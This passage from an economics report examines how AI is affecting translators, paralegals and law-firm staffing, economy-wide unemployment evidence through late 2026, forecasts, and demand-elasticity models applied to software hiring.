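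Translation can also increase trade. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) describes a study which found that American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17 to 21 percent when the site introduced machine translation between English and Spanish in 2014. The machine translated the listings, though some of the new trade may have needed a human translator, perhaps for a contract or a dispute. The additional income went mainly to sellers, delivery companies and eBay.

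The Chinese figures give a rough idea of how much the paid market would have to grow to keep translators as busy as before. Suppose machines do 30 percent of translation tasks alone, people post-edit 40 percent at twice their old speed, and they translate the other 30 percent from scratch. Each unit of translation then takes half as many human hours as before (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5), so the market would have to double. If post-editing were only 1.5 times as fast, the market would have to grow by about three quarters.

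Growth on that scale seems unlikely. Frey reports that US translation industry revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, about 10 percent, which is less than consumer prices rose over the same period. The number of words translated may have grown faster if prices per word fell, but translators' income depends on revenue.

Some linguists find work supporting machine translation, such as managing terminology, testing translation systems and deciding which texts need a human translator. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes employment in these roles as quite healthy, especially for people who understand how machine translation works. But an agency may need only a few such people to manage the work of many freelancers.

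Technology companies probably get much of the other new business. The Chinese translation industry's output fell in 2025, but 樊 notes that the official figure leaves out AI translation sold by technology companies. Total spending on translation may therefore have grown while spending on human translators fell.

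## How AI changes paralegal work and law-firm staffing

Paralegals are among the workers most exposed to AI, but official figures show no fall in their number in the US up to 2025. Most are salaried, so a drop in demand should reduce openings and jobs before pay, unlike in translation. Many law firms bill paralegals' time by the hour, which gives them an unusual reason to adopt AI slowly.

### What paralegals do and how well AI does it

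Paralegals do much of the preparation for lawyers' work. Their duties, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, include researching the law, investigating the facts of a case, drafting letters and contracts, and organizing documents. They also collect sworn statements, file papers with courts, arrange meetings with clients and witnesses, and help with exhibits at trial. A paralegal in a small firm may work on a case from beginning to end, while one in a large firm may do only one part of it. A job that consists mostly of reviewing documents is easier to eliminate than one that also involves calling witnesses.

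AI is already good at the reading and research in paralegal work. *Industry Reports*, from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, covers a February 2025 test that compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and putting events in order. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four tasks it was entered in, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vincent AI beat them at summarising, analysing transcripts and answering questions about documents, but not on every task it was entered in. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, which probably made their tools look better.

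In a second test, in October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about US law, such as whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. All four scored above the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). So a firm may not need specialised software for this work. The AI products had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or needed specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance, according to Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

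The lawyers in that test could not use generative AI, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that key vendors did not take part. Both tests are more than a year old, so current models probably do better. But neither covered filing papers, collecting statements or dealing with clients. AI can do some of this work, such as arranging a meeting, though an anxious client may want to speak to a person.

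### Who answers for mistakes

A lawyer is responsible for everything a firm files in court, even if someone else or an AI tool wrote it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since punished many other lawyers for similar mistakes. Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and some clients forbid their law firms from putting documents into AI tools.

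Checking AI drafts for invented citations reduces the time they save. Suppose a paralegal needs ten hours to research and draft a document with 30 citations, and AI produces a draft in minutes. If it takes six minutes to check each citation, AI saves about seven hours instead of ten. The firm can give the checking to a paralegal, who costs less than a lawyer.

Still, this responsibility protects lawyers' jobs better than paralegals'. Lawyers have always had to supervise paralegals and answer for their work. If AI writes the draft instead, the lawyer still has to review it, but the firm may not need the paralegal. Paralegals also do not need a licence, whereas many courts require certified reporters and interpreters. *Lawyers and Law Clerks*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, quotes the forecaster Yann Riviere, who thinks lawyers could be among the first professions to win complete protection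 from AI because of their ties to politics. Such protection might keep lawyers in work while still letting them replace support staff with AI.

Lawyers can also take over paralegals' tasks. Deborah Cole, a Chicago lawyer who used paralegals at a large firm to organise and file documents, told the ABA Journal that she now does this work herself with software. AI makes this practical for more lawyers, including those who now have too many cases to manage without help.

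### Hourly billing

Suppose a firm has two paralegals. Each costs $90,000 a year and bills clients for 1,400 hours at $150 an hour. Together they bring in $420,000 and cost $180,000. AI that costs $10,000 a year then lets one paralegal do the work of both. The table shows what the firm has left after paying for the paralegals and the AI.

| How clients pay | Two paralegals, no AI | One paralegal with AI |
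|---|---|---|
| By the hour | $240,000 | $110,000 |
| Fixed fee | $240,000 | $320,000 |

The firm that bills by the hour loses more than half of this income if it uses AI, while the firm with fixed fees gains a third. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend. If the hourly firm has enough other work, though, it can keep both paralegals busy and lose only the cost of the AI. Hourly billing therefore discourages AI use most in firms that are short of work.

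Many paralegals work for employers that don't bill clients for their time. About 16 percent work for government or for finance and insurance companies, according to the Bureau's figures. Many personal-injury firms take a share of the client's award instead of charging by the hour, so they keep whatever they save on staff. Corporate legal departments can also use AI for research they used to buy from law firms.

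New firms can build their prices around AI from the start. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The regulator said the system would not propose case law, where the risk of invented citations is high. Established firms also feel the competition, but they worry about the price of legal AI, according to Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow*.

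Hourly billing probably delays displacement more than it prevents it. Once clients refuse to pay for eight hours of document review that AI can do in minutes, the firm loses that revenue whether or not it uses AI, so it no longer has a reason to employ someone for the task.

### Employment, pay and vacancies

Neither official survey shows a decline in paralegal employment since 2023, though they differ on how much it grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 354,890 paralegals in its May 2023 survey of employers. By May 2025 the figure had risen 11 percent to 392,880, according to WageDex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*. In the household survey, reproduced in FRED's *Employed full time*, the number of full-time paralegals fell from 388,000 in 2022 to 371,000 in 2023, then rose about 2 percent to 378,000 in 2025. The household survey's estimates for a single occupation are noisy.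 The employer survey pools several years of responses, so it would be slow to show a recent fall.

Paralegal pay has also risen in line with pay for all occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median at $62,890 in May 2025, about 3 percent more than a year earlier.

The legal sector had over 1.2 million jobs in May 2026, up more than 7 percent in five years, according to Above the Law's *It's Still a Good Time to Be a Lawyer So Far* (2026), and it was still growing in August. But these figures include lawyers, and FindLaw notes that total employment could keep rising while firms cut traditional support jobs.

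The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its projections for paralegal employment in each of the last two years. It projected growth of 1.2 percent from 2023 to 2033, according to its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), and then about 0.2 percent from 2024 to 2034. The latest projection, for 2025 to 2035, appears to be a 0.3 percent decline, according to Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants*. Employment of legal secretaries is projected to fall more, by 6 percent by 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 43-6012.00*.

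These projections are a poor guide to what rapid AI progress would do. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

Paralegal vacancies in Britain look much worse than paralegal employment in the US. Listings fell by about 21 percent in the year to mid-2026, while all British vacancies fell by 7.1 percent, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026). Paralegal listings on the job board Adzuna were down 61 percent since August 2023, but the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose by 3.1 percent to a record 176,440. The analysis comes from GenieAI, which attributes the decline to AI and sells AI for legal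 work.

Listings can fall without employment falling. Suppose firms used to hire 18 paralegals a year for every 100 they employed, 15 to replace people who left and three to grow. If only 12 now leave and firms stop growing, listings fall by a third while the number of paralegals stays the same. That could explain the 21 percent fall, but a 61 percent fall is hard to explain this way. British firms are probably hiring too few paralegals to replace those who leave, although the figures don't show how much of this is due to AI.

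### Job cuts that firms attribute to AI

Several large law firms have cut support staff since late 2025, and some have named AI as a reason. Freshfields cited AI when it laid off paralegals in Manchester in September 2025, according to The Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles*. In November, Clifford Chance announced cuts to about 50 support jobs in London, reportedly because of AI and lower demand for some services (Legal Cheek, *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows*, 2026). Irwin Mitchell cut all its litigation paralegals the same month, according to RollOnFriday's *100s face axe Baker McKenzie AI reliance grows*.

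The largest cuts came in February 2026, when Baker McKenzie announced it would eliminate hundreds of jobs in areas such as research, marketing and secretarial work. The firm said it had reviewed how it works, "including through our use of AI", and also wanted greater efficiency. Recruiters quoted in ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?* thought inefficiency and high staffing costs were more likely than AI to be significant factors. One called AI an "accelerant" that had exposed inefficiencies in firms.

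Firms have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in such decisions. Clients may think a firm is modern if it attributes job cuts to AI, but in trouble if it says it is saving money. Baker McKenzie also advertises its investment in AI tools. Measuring AI's effect would require a comparison like Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's, but between law firms. The announcements show that managers now consider AI good enough to justify cutting support staff. Other firms may follow, and recruiters said in *How Much Can AI Be Blamed for Law Firm Layoffs?* (Harroff, 2026) that Baker McKenzie's decision could encourage them to do so.

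### What happened with e-discovery

Paralegals have faced similar fears about automation before. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Shannon Capone Kirk, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017) that in the late 1990s she spent weeks in warehouses and conference rooms marking relevant paper documents with Post-it notes. E-discovery software replaced much of this work by searching electronic documents.

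Software made document review much cheaper. In 1978, five television studios paid more than $2.2 million to have six million documents examined for an antitrust case, according to a 2011 New York Times article excerpted by TaxProf Blog (2011). By 2011, a company could analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. After inflation, the cost per document had fallen nearly twentyfold. In one study, software also found 95 percent of the relevant documents, while people found 51 percent, according to ComplexDiscovery.

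Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, predicted that one lawyer could do work that had once needed 500, and that the legal sector would probably employ fewer people. e-Court's *Cheaper Software*, which reprints the article containing his prediction, also quotes a consultant who pointed out that somebody still had to read the documents the software selected.

The number of full-time paralegals in the US rose 49 percent between 2000 and 2025, from 254,000 to 378,000, according to FRED's *Employed full time*. Total employment grew much more slowly. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to grow by 15 percent in ten years, according to Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies*, but it grew by 32 percent in eight years.

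Cheaper searches probably helped create some of this work. Companies were producing far more emails and files, and lawyers could afford to search them, which gave paralegals more to organise and review. The software may still have displaced some people, since employment might have grown faster without it.

The e-discovery precedent is more reassuring about demand than about the tasks left for paralegals. Paralegals who no longer had to search through boxes of documents could spend more time on research and drafting. AI now does research and drafting too, and filing papers and arranging meetings may not fill the time this frees. E-discovery also spread over more than a decade, which gave firms time to find other uses for their staff.

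On the other hand, AI lowers the cost of much legal work besides searching. Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so cheaper services could attract many new clients. AI also makes it easier to write long contracts and file lawsuits, which the other side then has to review or answer.

### How quickly paralegal jobs could go

Attrition could shrink this occupation quickly, because the 39,300 openings the Bureau expects each year equal about 10 percent of the paralegal workforce. If AI halved the paralegal hours needed per case within five years while legal work kept growing at 3.5 percent a year, roughly the pace of paralegal employment growth from 2016 to 2024, employment would fall by about 10 percent a year with hardly any layoffs. If jobs elsewhere were scarce and only 8 percent left each year, firms would have to lay off about 2 percent a year.

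Automation should affect paralegals later than workers in the other three occupations. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when it automates paralegal work, so it has a reason to wait until clients or competitors force the change. By contrast, a new robotaxi takes trips from drivers as soon as it is on the road, agencies can lower a freelance translator's rate on the next job, and companies can stop hiring junior programmers with little effect on this year's income.

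The change could be abrupt when it comes. A large client that stops paying for document review affects all its law firms at once, and a firm that has reorganised its work can close a whole team, as Irwin Mitchell did. Displacement should begin in personal-injury firms and companies' own legal departments, because they don't depend on hourly billing, which gives other firms a reason to delay automation. National employment figures could therefore look healthy for some time after paralegals in those workplaces have begun to be displaced.

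## Employment across the whole economy so far, and forecasts

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far. US unemployment has risen since 2022, but by about as much among workers with little exposure to AI as among those with a lot. However, people in the few most exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, and national figures would barely change even if those occupations shrank a lot.

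### Unemployment by exposure to AI

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides American workers into fifths by their occupation's exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed fifth.

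But a fifth of the workforce is over 30 million people, and AI does little of the work in most of their jobs. The exposure measure also dates from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so it may put some occupations in the wrong group.

SIEPR also cites research by Ramp, a payments company, which found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. The growth was mainly at the firms that spent the most on AI per worker. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI.

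### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they use AI instead of inferring it from their occupations. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark responded in late 2024, from 11 exposed occupations including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation, then used difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't.

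"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects," a study of Danish workers in 11 occupations, found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, and no occupation showed a significant effect. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job.

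Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but the study found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. This suggests that something other than AI caused most of the decline up to 2024.

However, the comparison would miss some kinds of displacement. A translation agency can lose work because its clients use AI, even if the agency doesn't. Employers can also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve. In both cases employment falls at workplaces that haven't adopted AI, which makes adopters look better by comparison.

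The data also end in December 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. The study is good evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but it can't show the effects of AI agents since then.

### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asked whether Americans are changing occupations faster than they did when earlier technologies spread. It used a dissimilarity index, which is normally half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether they are rises or falls:

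D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Suppose three occupations have 50, 30 and 20 percent of workers, and later 45, 32 and 23 percent. The index is half of 5 + 2 + 3, or 5 percent. At least 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

The Yale researchers tracked the index from ChatGPT's release and compared it with periods such as the spread of personal computers (Workplace Insight, *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*). Their October 2025 report found that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*). Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Yale Budget Lab still saw a largely stable labour market.

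Computers also took a long time to change the mix of jobs, so a slow start doesn't rule out a large effect later. The index doesn't measure changes within an occupation, so it would stay the same if firms replaced 25-year-old programmers with 45-year-old ones.

### Exposed workers are finding jobs more slowly

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) studied how often people find, lose and change jobs. They found clearer signs of an effect on workers of all ages.

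They used the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in successive months. They gave each person an exposure score based on occupation, using the same GPT-4 ratings as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They also gave each person an adoption score based on the share of job advertisements in their industry that asked for AI skills.

| Share of the occupation's tasks exposed to AI | Share of the labour force | Rise in unemployment rate since late 2022 |
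|---|---|---|
| Under 25 percent | 34 percent | 0.4 points |
| 25 to 50 percent | 43 percent | 0.4 points |
| 50 to 75 percent | 19 percent | 0.6 points |
| 75 percent or more | 4 percent | 1.4 points |

The most exposed group includes software developers, bookkeepers, data entry workers and writers. Unemployment in this group rose mainly because unemployed workers took longer to find jobs, while the rate of job loss rose only slightly. Workers in the group also became less likely to move straight from one job to another.

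Ahn and Carollo's results are closer to SIEPR's than they look. The two most exposed groups in the table make up 23 percent of the labour force, and their combined unemployment rate rose by about 0.74 points, almost the same as in SIEPR's most exposed fifth. The results differ more for the least exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo's figure of 0.4 points leaves out many first-time jobseekers, who have no previous occupation. When they assigned exposure scores to these people, the rise in the least exposed group was 0.9 points. The evidence for an AI effect on workers of all ages therefore comes mostly from the most exposed 4 percent.

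Some of the difference in job-finding also predates modern AI. Since 2023, unemployed people from highly exposed occupations in industries that use a lot of AI have been 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than people from less exposed occupations in industries that use little AI, after controlling for age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per job seeker. But without those controls, the gap between these groups has averaged 5.6 points since 2012, probably because specialised jobs take longer to find. Ahn and Carollo saw signs in early 2026 that hiring of highly exposed workers was recovering.

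### The normal rate of unemployment

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate that would remain without booms and recessions. Ahn and Carollo estimate that it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022. They split the labour force into four groups by AI exposure and adoption, and separated each group's job-loss and job-finding rates into a long-run trend and a business-cycle component. They then used the trends to calculate the natural rate as job loss ÷ (job loss + job finding).

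For example, in the group with high exposure and high adoption, about a quarter of the labour force, an average of 0.7 percent of employed members became unemployed each month since 2012, and 22.9 percent of unemployed members found work. With these figures, the formula gives an unemployment rate of about 3.0 percent. If the job-finding rate fell by three percentage points, the group's unemployment rate would rise to 3.4 percent, adding 0.1 points to the national rate. Ahn and Carollo attribute 0.12 points of the actual rise to this group and another 0.05 to highly exposed workers in industries that use less AI. Together, these amount to roughly 290,000 more unemployed people at any time.

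The estimate is very uncertain. The model assumes that business cycles last about three years, so a longer slump in office hiring could show up as a permanent change. A second method, based on how much job-finding chances differ between people, gives a similar rise of 0.09 to 0.14 points. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method assumes that the effect of AI adoption on job-finding has not changed since 2023. The estimated differences between people therefore grow as some industries advertise more AI jobs, even if actual job-finding rates don't diverge.

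### Why totals can hide a concentrated shock

According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), the US had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, 4.0 percent of the labour force, which implies a labour force of about 170 million. Suppose AI displaces a fifth of an occupation of one million people over a year, and 23 percent of the displaced workers still out of work find another job each month. By the end of the year, about 130,000 of the 200,000 displaced workers would have new jobs and 70,000 would be unemployed. The table shows how much this would raise unemployment in groups of different sizes.

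| Group | People | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| The occupation | 1 million | 7 points |
| Most exposed 4 percent of the labour force | 6.8 million | 1 point |
| Most exposed fifth | 34 million | 0.2 points |
| Whole labour force | 170 million | 0.04 points |

If one occupation of this size lost a fifth of its jobs and the displaced workers found new jobs at the normal rate, national unemployment would rise by about 0.04 points. That is too small to notice, since the national rate fell by more than twice as much in November 2026 alone. If the workers found jobs at half the normal rate, the rise would be about 0.07 points. The Yale index would rise by only about 0.1 points if one such occupation lost a fifth of its jobs. For national unemployment to rise by one point at the normal rate of finding jobs, about 25 occupations of this size would have to lose a fifth of their jobs at the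 same time.

Even large job losses in a small occupation barely change national unemployment. The US has only 73,900 translators and interpreters, so if all of them were out of work at once, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.04 percentage points. Growth elsewhere also hides losses. In the payroll data, experienced workers' employment grew in the same occupations where young workers' employment fell.

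A shock is more likely to show up in narrow groups of workers, but the Current Population Survey interviews too few people in any one occupation to measure it well. Payroll records are better for measuring narrow groups, but they don't show what happens to workers after they leave their jobs.

### Slow hiring in 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The government lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employment has grown by an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, slower than in previous years.

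Slow job growth has not raised unemployment, because the number of people looking for work has barely grown. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the average of 47,000 new jobs a month over the last three months is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero.

AI is probably not the main cause of November's US job losses. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Transport and warehousing lost the most jobs, 13,000, followed by government with 12,000. Financial firms, which use much more AI than most, lost 5,000. One month's figures are noisy, but they don't look like the result of AI replacing office workers.

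Slow hiring makes AI's effects harder to detect, because a firm that leaves a job vacant to save money looks the same in the data as one that gives the work to AI. It also makes displacement worse for workers, since they have fewer jobs to apply for.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The report comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the cuts companies announce. Employers attributed 28 percent of November's cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and the companies citing AI included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms.

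AI accounted for 142,393 announced cuts from January to November, 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent, but more than half of that decline came from government, which had made huge cuts the year before.

The cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of the 1.6 million layoffs and discharges that American employers make in a typical month. The monthly count also depends largely on a few large announcements. It was 20,992 in November but under 1,400 in October.

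The numbers could be too high or too low. Some announced cuts never happen, and others take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and much of that could come from attrition. SIEPR notes that some firms cut staff to free up money for AI investment or because they hired too many people during the pandemic. But the count leaves out jobs that firms stop filling, where human resources executives say AI's effect is more evident. Some firms may also avoid mentioning AI. Fortune reports that Amazon made large cuts while expanding its AI development, but said it was reducing bureaucracy.

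### Forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The forecast rests on a judgement about how quickly AI will improve and how readily firms will use it to replace people, rather than on labour market data, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

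Under the pool formula, unemployment would reach 10 percent if the rate at which workers become unemployed almost tripled, from 0.92 to 2.6 percent a month, while unemployed people kept finding jobs at the normal rate of 23 percent a month. It would also reach 10 percent if the first rate stayed at 0.92 percent and the job-finding rate fell to about 8 percent. Both rates were still close to normal in October 2026. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true, but the rates would have to change very quickly.

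Other technology leaders have gone further. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80 percent of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate combines the share of tasks that AI can profitably do with the average cost saving on each, so it depends on what AI could do at the time of the studies behind it, and AI can now do far more.

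In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), about the next five and 25 years. Most economists expected slightly faster growth but no sharp break with the past, according to Oman Observer. They thought rapid AI progress was unlikely, but expected it to bring much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs if it happened. The AI specialists had similar expectations.

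These forecasts are expert judgements, and few economists have lived through a comparable change. The survey suggests that much of the disagreement about jobs comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. The economists answered before METR reported in November that AI capabilities were growing faster, so some might now think rapid progress is more likely.

Boston Consulting Group estimated in April 2026 that AI would reshape more than half of American jobs within two to three years but fully replace far fewer. It reasoned that most jobs include tasks AI can't do reliably, and that companies are cautious about removing the people who approve the work. Both reasons weaken as AI gets more reliable. A job can also survive while fewer people do it, as when one paralegal with AI does the work of two.

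Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers, said in August 2026 that mass job loss was unlikely. That fits the study's finding that growth in other occupations offset most of the jobs young people lost in exposed ones. But he told the newspaper in April that AI would raise productivity faster than some earlier technologies, which took decades. If so, displaced workers will have less time to move to other jobs than in past transitions, and other occupations will have to grow sooner.

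## Where replacement work comes from and how long it takes

When AI makes a product or service cheaper, replacement work can come from three sources. Customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs as many workers as before. They may spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs in other industries. Firms may also create new tasks for people. Economies have replaced huge numbers of lost jobs in these ways, but the new jobs often took decades to appear, and many went to younger people in other places.

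### More sales of the cheaper product

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model of cloth-making to work out when automation raises employment in the industry it affects. Suppose a worker makes A metres of cloth an hour and earns a wage of w. If competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost, a metre costs p = w ÷ A. If customers buy D(p) metres at that price, the industry needs this many hours of work:

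L = D(p) ÷ A

When A rises by 1 percent, each metre takes about 1 percent less work. The price also falls by about 1 percent, so sales rise by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. The net effect on employment is the difference between the two. In logarithms, which make the rule exact for large changes when ε is constant:

change in ln L = (ε − 1) × change in ln A

Suppose AI raises output per worker by 0.30 in logs, which is 35 percent, and the price falls by 26 percent.

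| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +16 percent | −14 percent |
| 1 | +35 percent | none |
| 1.5 | +57 percent | +16 percent |

The same productivity gain can cut employment by about 15 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, or raise it by about 15 percent if the elasticity is 1.5. Bessen points out that when demand is elastic, faster automation creates jobs faster.

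The rule depends on the price falling as much as the labour cost, but a firm with few competitors can keep its price and take the saving as profit. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that American industries that use AI intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that customers get the whole saving.

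Most firms pay for things other than labour. If wages are half of a firm's costs, a gain of 0.30 in output per worker lowers the price by only about 0.15. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 7 percent, whereas it would rise by 16 percent if labour were the only cost. Employment in the industry grows only if the elasticity is above 2, and the cost of the AI raises this threshold further.

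The rule fails completely when no human part of the task remains, as with robotaxi rides. Bessen thought full automation was rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. He therefore expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs for the next ten or twenty years, with some drivers and warehouse workers as possible exceptions. He based this partly on how poorly AI did many tasks in 2019, and AI can now do far more of them.

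Even where the rule holds, it compares employment before and after customers have adjusted. An employer can stop hiring in the month it starts using AI, but its prices may not change until contracts come up for renewal, and customers need time to think of new uses for a cheaper service.

### Why demand eventually saturates

Demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. Bessen takes the explanation from the nineteenth-century engineer Jules Dupuit, who noticed that people value the same good differently for different uses. When stone is expensive, people buy it only where nothing else will do. As it gets cheaper, they use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. A price cut leads to many new purchases while stone is still too expensive for most uses, but only a few once people have nearly all the stone they want.

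Bessen estimated how the elasticity changed in three American industries.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed over three times as much labour. Later, demand grew more slowly than output per hour. The number of production workers in the industry that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of that decline.

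Bessen describes the elasticities as very rough, and they depend on an assumed shape for the demand curve. All three industries also became very large, so we can't use them to estimate how often cheaper production fails to attract more buyers. The general pattern is still useful for thinking about AI. Legal services may resemble cotton in 1810, since many potential clients can't afford them, while demand for paid translation looks closer to saturation.

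Demand for cotton took well over a century to go from elastic to inelastic. If AI sharply cuts the cost of a service within a few years, demand for it could grow and then saturate while the same people are still working in it.

### Demand for software

Software is the best current test because AI has made code much cheaper to write and companies always seem to want more software. People who expect programming jobs to grow often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the idea to software but leaves open whether demand will grow by more than costs fall.

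AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of finished software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions ready for use). Releases rose less because people still have to review the code and decide what to ship.

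If each developer produces 30 percent more finished software, people have to use 30 percent more of it to keep the same number of developers busy. So far consumers don't seem to be doing so. Demirer and colleagues found that many more new apps have appeared on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied. Their data leave out software that companies commission or write for themselves, which is what many programmers work on.

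The evidence on business software is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that purchased software has gained a larger share of US investment. It also cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped buying at least one product because it could build what it needed with AI agents. Software built this way still counts as new demand, but it may create little work for programmers because a few employees with agents may supply it.

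The best evidence on hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub when it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. These firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules that predated Copilot, and they were more likely to buy it at a review than between reviews. Because fast-growing firms tend to adopt AI first, the study compares firms whose reviews came early with firms still waiting for theirs, rather than adopters with non-adopters.

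A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers. This implies that firms that adopted Copilot because of the review cut their technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers and the number of people leaving didn't change.

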